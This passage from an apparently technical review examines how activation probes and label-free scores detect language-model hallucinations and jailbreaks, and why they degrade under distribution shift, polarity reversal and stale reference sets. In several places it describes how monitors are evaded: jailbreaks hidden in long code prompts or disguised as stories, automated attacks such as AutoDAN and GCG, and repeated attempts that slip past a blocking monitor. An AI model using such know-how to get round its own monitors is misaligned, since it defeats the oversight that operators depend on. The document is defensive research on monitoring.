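*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a similar result in three language models. A single direction, the difference between the two averages, carried most of the signal, and removing it reduced detection to chance. Directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, while the cosine between directions from parts of the same dataset was about seven times as large.

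The paper gives two possible explanations: different datasets may contain different kinds of hallucination, or the directions may reflect formatting and other quirks of each dataset. It argues for the first because directions agree within a dataset. But both the format and the kind of error are usually consistent within a dataset, so either could produce this agreement. A better test would present the same questions and errors in several formats. If the direction changed with the format, the detector would be picking up the format.

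### Polarity reversal

In the same model, a cosine of −0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.24, which means the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order. The mean-shift study reports only absolute cosines, so we can't tell whether this happens in its data.

The relationship between Dahlem and colleagues' conductance scores and hallucination reversed between datasets. Hallucinations were associated with low conductance (over-concentrated attention) on HaluEval and high conductance (over-diffuse attention) on MedHallu. On average, the third of answers with the lowest conductance contained 47.5% of HaluEval's hallucinations, and the third with the highest contained 45.1% of MedHallu's. TruthfulQA's hallucinations were spread evenly across the thirds.

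On Pythia-160M, a very small model, the averages for hallucinated and correct answers were 2.6 standard deviations apart on HaluEval and 0.3 apart in the opposite direction on MedHallu. With normal distributions, these gaps would give AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.58 if the sign were chosen separately for each dataset. Keeping HaluEval's sign would lower the MedHallu figure to 0.42. Most of the loss would therefore come from the weaker signal, and the rest from the reversal. Length accounts for part of the large gap on HaluEval, and perhaps for the reversal.

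Dahlem and colleagues estimate that a user would need 50 to 100 labelled examples to set the sign and the threshold. That may not be enough for a weak signal. If the true AUROC is 0.58 and the sample has equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers, a user would choose the wrong sign about 15% of the time with 50 examples and about 7% of the time with 100. The sign can also vary within a dataset. It was the same for short and long answers in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Dahlem and colleagues attribute the mismatches to noisy estimates.

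Like attention-based scores, the energy score can reverse when the data change. Higher values indicated failure on one of TriviaQA and SQuAD and success on the other. Setting a new threshold or collecting more normal examples can't correct a reversal, because only labelled failures show whether high or low scores indicate failure.

### Stale reference sets

A trusted reference set describes what was normal when somebody collected it. If users start asking about a new topic, a monitor that measures distance from the set will flag their questions, whether or not the model answers well. Even a change in the mix of true and false statements can make nearly every input look unusual, as it did for the science questions in the tests on "quirky" models.

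Continually adding recent inputs to a monitor's reference data can help it adapt to change, but can also make it classify failures as normal. Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoor monitor, for example, widens its normal range after every alarm. This stops repeated false alarms, but an attack that has set off the alarm once may not set it off again.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes how to tell whether a jailbreak detector has a stale reference set or a drifting threshold. To test the threshold, one keeps the reference set fixed and measures false alarms on a different collection of harmless prompts. To test the reference set, one changes its contents, sets the threshold again each time, and measures how many attacks of each kind the detector still catches.

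Replacing the model is a more drastic change. The 500th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th in another's, so stored activations and learned weights don't carry over. *CHORD* (2026) found that ordinary trained detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68 when only the benchmark changed, but were near chance when moved between model families. Obeso and colleagues did get their probes to work on text written by other models, but each probe still used activations from the model it was trained on.

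### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a jailbreak detector gets worse. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. Their detector is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts, so it doesn't monitor the activations of the model under attack. When they trained it on the first month of data and then left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

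They then retrained the detector every week on its own decisions, with no new human labels. With the threshold set for 0.1% false alarms, this cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same rate as retraining with correct labels.

A detector can adapt to gradual changes in the data by learning from its own labels. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 and attacks score 10, with the threshold at 5, and the attacks' score drops by 1 each week. A fixed detector misses the attacks once they score below 5. Another detector resets its threshold each week to half the score of the latest attacks it caught. When attacks score 5, it lowers the threshold to 2.5, so it still catches them at 4 the next week. But if the attacks' score drops from 10 to 4 in a single week, this detector will label them harmless and then learn from those wrong labels.

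The retrained detector caught only 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of GCG prompts, two automated attacks that were not in the data. Self-training also failed when the first detector was too weak. After a single week of labelled data, the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with self-training and 98.0% without it, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

In a variant closer to an activation probe, Piet and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a classifier on top of it. The classifier caught 96.4% of jailbreaks without retraining, 99.9% when retrained on correct labels, and 95.6% when retrained on its own labels. The drop from 96.4% to 95.6% is small and comes from a single run, but it means the main result may not carry over to probes.

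The speed of drift is also partly an assumption. Most of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on one website, and Piet and colleagues used the site's vote counts to simulate which ones people would use each day. They also assumed that attackers don't try to evade the detector. A determined attacker would have strong reason to make the sudden change that self-training can't adapt to.

For such jumps, Piet and colleagues propose a second method, which tests what a suspicious prompt does. It replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others in turn and counts how many kinds of harmful answer a model gives. It caught 40% of AutoDAN prompts and 59% of GCG prompts. It takes much more computation per prompt, but it doesn't depend on the new attack resembling an old one.

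### Reasoning before answering

A detector's scores can change even when the questions stay the same. Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors on direct answers and on answers given after written reasoning. With reasoning, AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%) of detector, model, dataset, reasoning prompt and grading rule. About half would be expected to fall if reasoning made no difference, so AUROC tended to fall with reasoning but did not do so consistently.

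Each detector appears in 96 combinations. AUROC fell in 64 of these for perplexity, 53 for LLM-Check's hidden score, 48 for EigenScore and 41 for LLM-Check's attention score. The attention score's low count doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that methods based on internal states suffer most, though a count ignores the size of the changes.

Reasoning also changed the distribution of both LLM-Check scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores of wrong answers bunched together and moved toward values that normally indicate a sound answer. A threshold set on direct answers would therefore be wrong for answers given after reasoning, so reasoning can cause both threshold drift and ranking decay at once.

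Part of the decay may come from the errors that reasoning removes. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. It is visibly unsure on 25 of them, and the detector ranks these errors above every right answer. The other 15 are confident mistakes, which the detector can't distinguish from right answers, so the AUROC is 0.81. If reasoning corrects the 25 unsure answers and they come to look like the other right ones, the model makes far fewer errors, but the AUROC falls to 0.5, no better than chance, even though the remaining 15 errors haven't changed.

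Reasoning can also make a mistake more convincing. When asked about Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer and cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its reported certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Yet 3 of 15 sampled answers named the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, so there was still some disagreement for EigenScore to measure.

### Detectors that kept working

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found a probe that survived several changes. Each prompt lists eight names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. A probe reads the correct task from the hidden state, and the monitor compares it with the model's answer:

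$$c = \begin{cases} +\,\text{probe confidence} & \text{if probe and answer agree} \\ -\,\text{probe confidence} & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

A low $c$ signals an error. Ravulapalli and colleagues froze the probe and then changed the vocabulary, or the style or amount of the distracting text. Averaged over these three changes and six models, the AUROC of $c$ was 0.10 higher than that of the model's own confidence, only slightly less than the 0.12 advantage on unchanged data.

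A steady advantage over the model's confidence doesn't show that the AUROC itself held steady, because both scores can get worse together. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, so the advantage came from the comparison with the answer. When two changes were combined, the average advantage fell to about 0.07, and for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, $c$ did worse than the model's confidence by up to 0.15.

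Results for robot-control monitors are mixed. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its supervised probe, VLA-TuG, is designed to raise an alarm before the robot fails. The paper measures the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%.

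| Monitor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Familiar skills | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 68 | 40 | 68 | 39 |
| SAFE-LSTM, another trained probe | 65 | 40 | 63 | 30 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70 | 31 | 71 | 16 |
| STAC, consistency of planned actions | 21 | 28 | 25 | 22 |

Podolinsky and colleagues say their calibration guarantees weaken gradually as the data shift. But VLA-TuG's detection score loses most of its advantage as soon as the tasks are new, and hardly any more when a whole skill, such as stacking, is new. The Mahalanobis score, which here compares the distance to past failures with the distance to past successes, falls to chance.

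VLA-TuG's method for setting thresholds did help. It gives a threshold only when calibration data provide evidence that both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught in time will meet their targets. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate met its target in 40% to 86% of the runs where the method gave a threshold, depending on the target, compared with at most 21% for two standard methods. For most targets, though, it gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. That is still better for an operator than a threshold that doesn't work, but it means the comparison partly reflects the method's ability to skip difficult cases.

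Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe on robot runs in which a black rectangle hid part of the camera image. In tests that used only steps from failed runs, its AUROC for detecting steps shortly before a failure was 0.97 with the rectangle and 0.69 when the image shook instead. The 0.97 is probably too high because the training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions. A simpler score, based on the direction between the averages of failed and successful runs, barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64, but was worse than the probe in both tests. With successful runs added to the test on shaking images, both methods scored about 0.73.

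In all three studies, the monitored model and the definition of failure stayed the same, and the researchers had labelled failures from which to learn the sign. In *Legible Failures*, the prompt also always contained the right answer, which helped the probe. None of this holds for a monitor that moves from trivia to summaries, where both the cause and the definition of an error may change.

### Do label-free scores transfer better?

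A label-free score might transfer to new data better than a probe, because it has no learned weights to go out of date. A fair test would fix the layer, sign and threshold of both methods on old data, then compare their performance on the same new data. Comparing how much each method's performance drops would favor a score that started near chance, because its performance has little room to fall.

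A predictor can fail on new data solely because its settings were chosen for a different dataset. ReDeEP fits no classifier, but someone has to choose its attention heads, layers and weights. On Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied texts, Dubanowska and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. They recommend testing unsupervised methods on new datasets in the same way as trained ones.

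Results are mixed when trained and training-free methods are tested on the same new data. In *CHORD*'s test on unseen benchmarks, InterrogateLLM, which needs no training and tries to reconstruct the question from the answer, had an AUROC of 0.72. The ordinary trained detectors scored 0.64 to 0.68, and CHORD, which is also trained, scored 0.78. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) trained a probe on TriviaQA and tested it on CoQA and PopQA. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 5 to 16 percentage points lower than that of probes trained on those datasets, but 20 to 30 points higher than that of scores based on output probabilities.

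Label-free scores have a clearer advantage when the model changes. EigenScore compares a model's hidden states only with each other, so the same formula works on any model whose hidden states are accessible. A probe has to be retrained for each new model. EigenScore still needs a new threshold, and the best layer may differ.

STAC, which was also tested on robots, needs no training either, and it compares planned actions instead of reading activations. Its score rose slightly, from 21 on familiar tasks to 28 on new ones. VLA-TuG, a trained probe, fell from 68 to 40 but was still the better monitor on new tasks.

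## What can unlabelled signals not establish, even in principle?

No statistic computed from a model's activations alone can detect every failure that occurs when data change. Suppose a model correctly names the mayor of a town, and the next day the town elects someone else. If a user asks the same question again, the model gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Its activations are the same as before, so any score computed from them is also the same. A method that samples several answers may give a slightly different score each time, but the election doesn't change how likely each score is.

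*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) argues that factual truth lies outside the model, so in the worst case no internal signal can certify it. A system can still check whether an answer follows from evidence that someone has decided to trust. If the prompt included a news report about the election, the activations would be different, and a monitor might detect the conflict between the report and the old mayor's name. But as Karpowicz also points out, an answer can follow from the evidence and still be false, as the old mayor's name would if the evidence were last month's newspaper.

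This argument applies only to failures that depend on the outside world. Whether a summary agrees with its source depends only on the two texts, and 46 × 53 is always 2438. Once someone has defined compliance, whether an answer complies with a harmful request also depends only on the text. The prompt and the answer contain enough information to identify these failures, but a single statistic discards most of it. Suppose a score of 5 can come from trivia questions, where 10% of answers with that score are wrong, or from legal questions, where 60% are. If half the answers with that score come from each type, 35% of them are wrong. If users stop asking trivia questions, the figure rises to 60%, even though no answer has changed from right to wrong.

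### When failures and successes swap

No score computed from activations without labels can guarantee an AUROC above 0.5 for every possible set of labels. If we swapped all the successes and failures without changing the activations, a score with an AUROC of $a$ would then have an AUROC of $1-a$. If we fix the number of failures and average over all the ways of choosing which answers fail, every score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

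A complete swap of right and wrong answers is unlikely, but some right answers can become wrong when facts change. Suppose a monitor ranks 20 wrong answers above 80 right ones, for an AUROC of 1. Then 20 of the right answers, with scores typical of the 80, go out of date. The monitor still ranks the 20 old errors above the 60 answers that remain right, but it can't distinguish the 20 new errors from those 60. Its AUROC falls to 0.75 even though no score has changed.

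Even knowing that two examples have different labels may not reveal which is which. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only such pairs. If one labelling fits all the pairs, so does its reverse, and the pairs alone can't distinguish the two. When pairs share examples, they form chains, and one known label determines all the others in its chain. The yes-and-no pairs that CCS uses share no examples, so a thousand questions have $2^{1000}$ labellings in which exactly one of each pair is true. CCS narrows these down by requiring the labels to come from a linear probe, but that doesn't ensure that the probe tracks truth.

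### Estimating accuracy without labels

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) study when one can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without labelling any of it. They assume perfect knowledge of the old inputs and labels, $p_s(x,y)$, and of the new inputs, $p_t(x)$, but not of $p_t(y\mid x)$, the chance that a new input $x$ has the label $y$. They prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only when the available information and assumptions leave a single possible $p_t(y\mid x)$.

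Suppose that two versions of $p_t(y\mid x)$ fit the information equally well. Consider a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first version gives label 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever the second gives it a higher probability. Its error rate is higher under the first version than under the second. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no method can tell which error rate is correct.

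The same reasoning applies to a monitor if $x$ is the activations and $y$ records whether the answer was a failure. Suppose a monitor gives every answer a high or a low score. On the old data, half the answers were failures, and 80% of failures and 20% of successes scored high. On the new data, 65% of all answers score high, compared with 50% before. The new failure rate depends on what we assume has stayed the same:

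| Assumption | What stays the same | New failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80% of high-scoring and 20% of low-scoring answers are failures | 59% |
| Label shift | 80% of failures and 20% of successes score high | 75% |

Under covariate shift, the rate is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 20% = 59%. Under label shift, it must be 75%, because 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%, the observed share of answers that scored high. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If 90% of the new answers scored high, label shift would be impossible, because it allows at most 80%. But 65% is compatible with both, and more unlabelled answers wouldn't help us choose between them.

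Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which relies on an assumption. If a classifier got 200 of 1,000 labelled old examples wrong, ATC sets a confidence threshold that exactly 200 of them fall below. If 350 of 1,000 new examples fall below that threshold, it estimates an error rate of 35%. Some of the 200 old examples below the threshold may have been classified correctly. If 80 were, there were also 80 errors above the threshold, and the two groups cancel out. ATC assumes that they will cancel out on the new data too. If only errors above the threshold become more common, it will underestimate the error rate.

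This assumption held well in some tests on image classifiers. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the better version of ATC had an average error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the best alternative. But when familiar categories contained kinds of objects absent from training, its average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset. ATC was still the best method there, but an operator without labels could not have known how large its error was.

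Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of possible labels, where the set should include the right label at least, say, 90% of the time for every class, not just on average. They prove that two situations can produce identical unlabelled data but require different thresholds for including a label. A rule that works in both without labels must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

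Suppose a monitor has to catch 90% of failures, and out of 1,000 new answers, 100 have high scores, 100 have medium scores and the rest have low scores. All the failures might have high scores, or half of them might have medium ones. The unlabelled scores are the same in both cases, so to catch 90% of failures in either case, the monitor has to flag most of the medium-scoring answers. In the first case, all of those alarms are false. A monitor that flags every answer would catch every failure without labels, but it would be useless.

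Han and colleagues also show that an average can hide this problem. When a classifier moved from sketches to photographs, prediction sets based on a single threshold contained the right label 97% of the time overall, but only 46% of the time for the worst of 345 classes. Similarly, a monitor could do well overall while missing most failures of one kind. The theorem allows for any change in the data, and Han and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out label-free methods when there is good reason to believe the change is more limited.

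### Learning from true statements alone

A trusted reference set contains only examples of normal behaviour. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could ever learn to spot hallucinations from true statements alone. They model this as a game with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it, which they call a "language". An adversary secretly chooses one world, $K$, as the real one, then shows the detector its true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as each eventually appears.

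$G$ is the set of statements that the language model can produce, and the detector can query whether any given statement is in $G$. After each step, it guesses whether $G$ contains a statement that is false in $K$. It succeeds if, whatever the adversary does, its guesses are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could work out which world is real from the true statements, which is an old problem in learning theory. Few infinite lists of worlds allow it, because true statements can't rule out a world in which all of them are true and other statements are true as well.

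*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a collection containing the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. If we number all statements, these sets correspond to a world where every statement is true and worlds where exactly one is false. Suppose the model can produce every statement, and an adversary shows the detector the statements in order but holds back statement 1. If the detector never guesses that the model hallucinates, the adversary never shows statement 1, so that statement is false and the detector is wrong. If the detector does guess that the model hallucinates, the adversary shows statement 1 and holds back the next unseen statement instead. If this repeats forever, every statement eventually appears, so they are all true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector guessed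 infinitely many times that it did.

Labelled errors solve the problem for every countable list of worlds. In this version of the game, the adversary goes through all statements, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector checks whether the model can produce any statement labelled false. Finding one proves that the model hallucinates. Until then, the detector guesses that the model doesn't.

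The detector in this game only has to decide whether the model ever hallucinates, which we already know current models do, whereas a real monitor has to judge individual answers. The detector also has no access to activations, so the theorem doesn't directly address whether they contain useful information. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications strengthen the negative result, since the detector gets error-free data and unlimited time and computing power. They are right about those simplifications, but the game also requires the detector to eventually stop making mistakes in every possible world, and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.8 could be useful without meeting that requirement.

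The positive result is also weaker than it may seem, because it assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a label. The detector never has to classify a statement that nobody has labelled, but classifying such statements is the purpose of a monitor. The theorem supports collecting labelled errors but doesn't show that a few hundred would be enough.

### Unusual features and unfamiliar inputs

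Anomaly scores based on activations can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because such inputs need not produce unusual activations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because its training had not required it to distinguish them. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

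Measures of uncertainty do not reliably separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A photo of several objects can make a classifier uncertain which label to choose, even if the photo closely resembles the training data. A classifier can also be confident about an object it has never seen. Li, Lu and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Averaged over many models and datasets, those thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

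Having more data from familiar inputs doesn't necessarily help. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have the same spread but a mean of 2. Someone who knew the familiar distribution perfectly might score each input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring each input by its value gives 0.92, but choosing that score requires knowing that unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher values. If unfamiliar inputs instead had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, distance from 0 would have an AUROC of 0.30. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which score to use.

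Larger models reduce the errors only slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult test. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might do better. The practical methods they tested did worse, largely because many directions in the features were irrelevant to telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and the useful directions varied from one kind of unfamiliar image to another.

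These results may apply less strongly to language models, which have to distinguish far more than three kinds of things to predict text well.

### The link between uncertainty and error

These theorems rule out methods that work in every possible case, but a monitor only has to work on the answers it receives. Models are often less certain when they are wrong, and many label-free scores rely on this. Let $f(s)$ be the failure rate among answers with uncertainty score $s$. For the score to rank answers usefully, $f(s)$ should generally rise with $s$ on the data where the monitor is used. To predict how many alarms will be correct, we need the stronger assumption that $f(s)$ has not changed since it was last measured. This is the covariate-shift assumption applied to the score.

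There is some evidence that the link can hold when the questions change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compares the average log-probability of an answer's tokens with supervised estimators that predict from the question whether a model will answer correctly. The log-probability did at least as well on familiar kinds of questions and much better on new ones. The paper's explanation is that the supervised estimators learn which kinds of questions are easy, while the log-probability measures how the model generates its answer and so doesn't depend on the mix of questions. That claim of independence is probably too strong, since the same log-probability can go with different accuracy on different questions.

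How well confidence predicts correctness also depends on the model. On coding tasks, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) found that confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 for Qwen3-Coder, but only 0.54 to 0.57 for gpt-oss. Methods trained on the hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.83 across the two models, so the hidden states contained information about correctness that confidence didn't capture.

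*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when the link fails. It proposes that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that knows a lot about Barack Obama may answer that he was born in Chicago, because it strongly associates him with that city. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where he studied.

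One study tested error detectors on 12,293 factual questions. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as "associated" if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. On LLaMA-3-8B, detectors separated the other errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.48 to 0.69. Some difference between the hidden states of the two groups of errors is expected, because the groups were defined by what happens inside the model. But interventions on other parts of the model also showed that associated errors closely resembled correct answers.

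Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least-known subjects and 29% on the best-known ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. A detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on associated errors and 0.90 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of about 0.90 on the least-known subjects and 0.81 on the best-known ones. A test that mostly used obscure subjects would therefore overstate the link between uncertainty and error for users who ask about famous people.

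An operator can test the assumption directly by labelling a random sample of answers from actual use, grouping them by score, and checking whether the failure rate rises with the score. Comparing these rates with older ones would also show whether $f(s)$ has changed. The sample has to include answers that raised no alarm, because confident errors would be among them. If 300 randomly chosen low-scoring answers contain no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate among such answers is below 1%.

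Setting a threshold can take more work because it requires examples of failures. If the operator sets the threshold at the lowest score among 29 randomly sampled failures, it has a 95% chance of catching at least 90% of failures from the same source. If 2% of answers are failures, finding 29 of them means checking about 1,450 answers. Halving the error in a threshold takes about four times as many labels (Han et al.). The operator must also repeat the test from time to time because $f(s)$ can change while the distribution of scores stays the same.

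## How far may a monitoring system rely on these signals?

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are failures. A monitor catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other outputs. It therefore raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct. It also misses 20 failures. Whether this is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm.

This monitor is very useful if each alarm sends the output to a human reviewer, because the 575 flagged outputs contain 80 failures, while 575 picked at random would contain about six. A false alarm only makes the reviewer read one extra output.

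The operator could instead have the model decline to answer whenever the alarm goes off. The failure rate would drop from 1% of all answers to 0.2% of the 9,425 that users still receive, but users would lose 495 good answers to avoid 80 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than six times as much harm as withholding a good one. This may be true for questions about drug doses, but probably isn't for film trivia.

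Both kinds of error do more harm when the monitor blocks outputs to prevent misuse. It would block 5% of legitimate requests, and people seeking to misuse the model can try again after being blocked. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 67%.

Certifying that a model is safe is the most demanding use, because it depends on the 20 failures that raised no alarm.

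The monitor in this example is also better than most label-free scores. If the scores of failures and successes follow normal distributions with the same spread, catching 80% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of 0.96. The table shows how weaker scores would perform on the same 10,000 outputs, with 495 false alarms each.

| AUROC | Failures caught, of 100 | Alarms that are right |
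|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 11 | 1 in 45 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.90 | 57 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.96 | 80 | 1 in 7 |

EigenScore is near the top row on OpenHalDet's question-answering tasks, and perplexity is near the second. A score in the top row would double the number of failures a reviewer finds, but even that score would be a poor basis for blocking anything.

### A second check before blocking

An alarm can trigger a better check instead of blocking the output. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's. It confirms 64 of the 80 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 72% of the remaining alarms are right. However, the two monitors together miss 36 failures, compared with 20 for the first alone. The second check can be slow and resource-intensive, since it examines fewer than 6% of the outputs.

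*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores Claude's activations as it writes. When the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model examines the whole exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two models' scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't affect users, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe escalated far too much traffic to be used for blocking on its own, but it worked well as a first filter.

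OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two of its GPT-5.6 models in 2026. According to the models' system card, the classifiers look for signs that a model may be about to produce harmful content. An alarm pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design for a newer model.

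Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect cyber misuse of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also tested a version in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

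### Why the deployed monitors are supervised

All three companies train their classifiers to detect a particular kind of harm, and none of these monitors looks for wrong answers or hallucinations. The companies' researchers say they read activations mainly to save computation. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

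These companies probably train their probes on labelled examples because they know what they want to catch and can produce examples of it. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled many of the prompts for Google DeepMind's probes. Anthropic's probe learned from synthetic exchanges that another classifier had scored for harmfulness, so supervised training doesn't require people to label every example.

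Labels also let a company decide how much each type of error should count. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight because real attacks are very rare.

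Supervised probes can still fail on inputs that differ from their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained several on short prompts and tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts, mostly computer code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, probably because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed a short request in the average. A probe that took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3%. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

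OpenAI's published figures cover all the stages of its system together, so they don't show how much the activation classifiers contributed. The system caught 95% of deliberately difficult biological test cases and 81% of the cyber ones. In every round of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had more access than an ordinary attacker, found cyber jailbreaks that worked across many requests, often within hours. Any monitor can become weaker when someone optimises prompts, or the model's own training, against it.

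### When combining signals helps

A second signal helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two separate language-model classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. The probe's scores agreed less with those of the classifiers than the classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the better classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe uses far less compute. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the test data, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did nearly as well.

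A signal that is weak alone can still be useful when combined with others, as output probabilities were in the captioning study by Chen, Yang and colleagues.

Combining more of the same kind of signal seems to help less. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) trained a separate detector on every layer and every attention head of three vision-language models, then combined up to ten of the best. Across the three models and two sets of questions about images, its best version beat the best earlier method in five of six cases, but only by 0.004 to 0.034 in AUROC, and lost in the sixth by 0.029. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On one dataset, adding attention detectors to the hidden-state detectors lowered the AUROC for all three models.

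These combinations mostly rely on labels to set the weights. Someone without labels could average several label-free scores, but a score with the wrong polarity would cancel out a good one.

### What a few labels buy

Polarity, meaning whether a high score predicts failure or success, takes the fewest labels to determine. If a score's true AUROC is 0.75, ten labeled failures and ten labeled successes will show the right direction about 99% of the time. For a weak score, such as conductance on MedHallu, even a hundred labels sometimes give the wrong direction.

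Measuring how good the score is takes more. A standard approximation by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ measured on $m$ failures and $n$ successes:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{mn}}$$

With 50 failures and 50 successes and a measured AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is 0.049, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. A useless score would usually land between 0.39 and 0.61. A hundred labels can therefore show that a score with an AUROC of 0.75 is better than guessing, but usually not that it is better than a score with an AUROC of 0.70.

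The same hundred labels can be used to check roughly whether the signal only tracks output length, by computing one AUROC for the shorter half of the outputs and another for the longer half. If failures are spread evenly between the halves, the average of the two AUROCs is about as precise as the original figure. But if 45 of the 50 failures are in the longer half, the shorter half has only five, which is too few for a precise estimate.

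Finding the failures takes the most work. If 1% of outputs fail, finding 50 failures takes about 5,000 random checks. Checking only flagged outputs would make the monitor look better than it is.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

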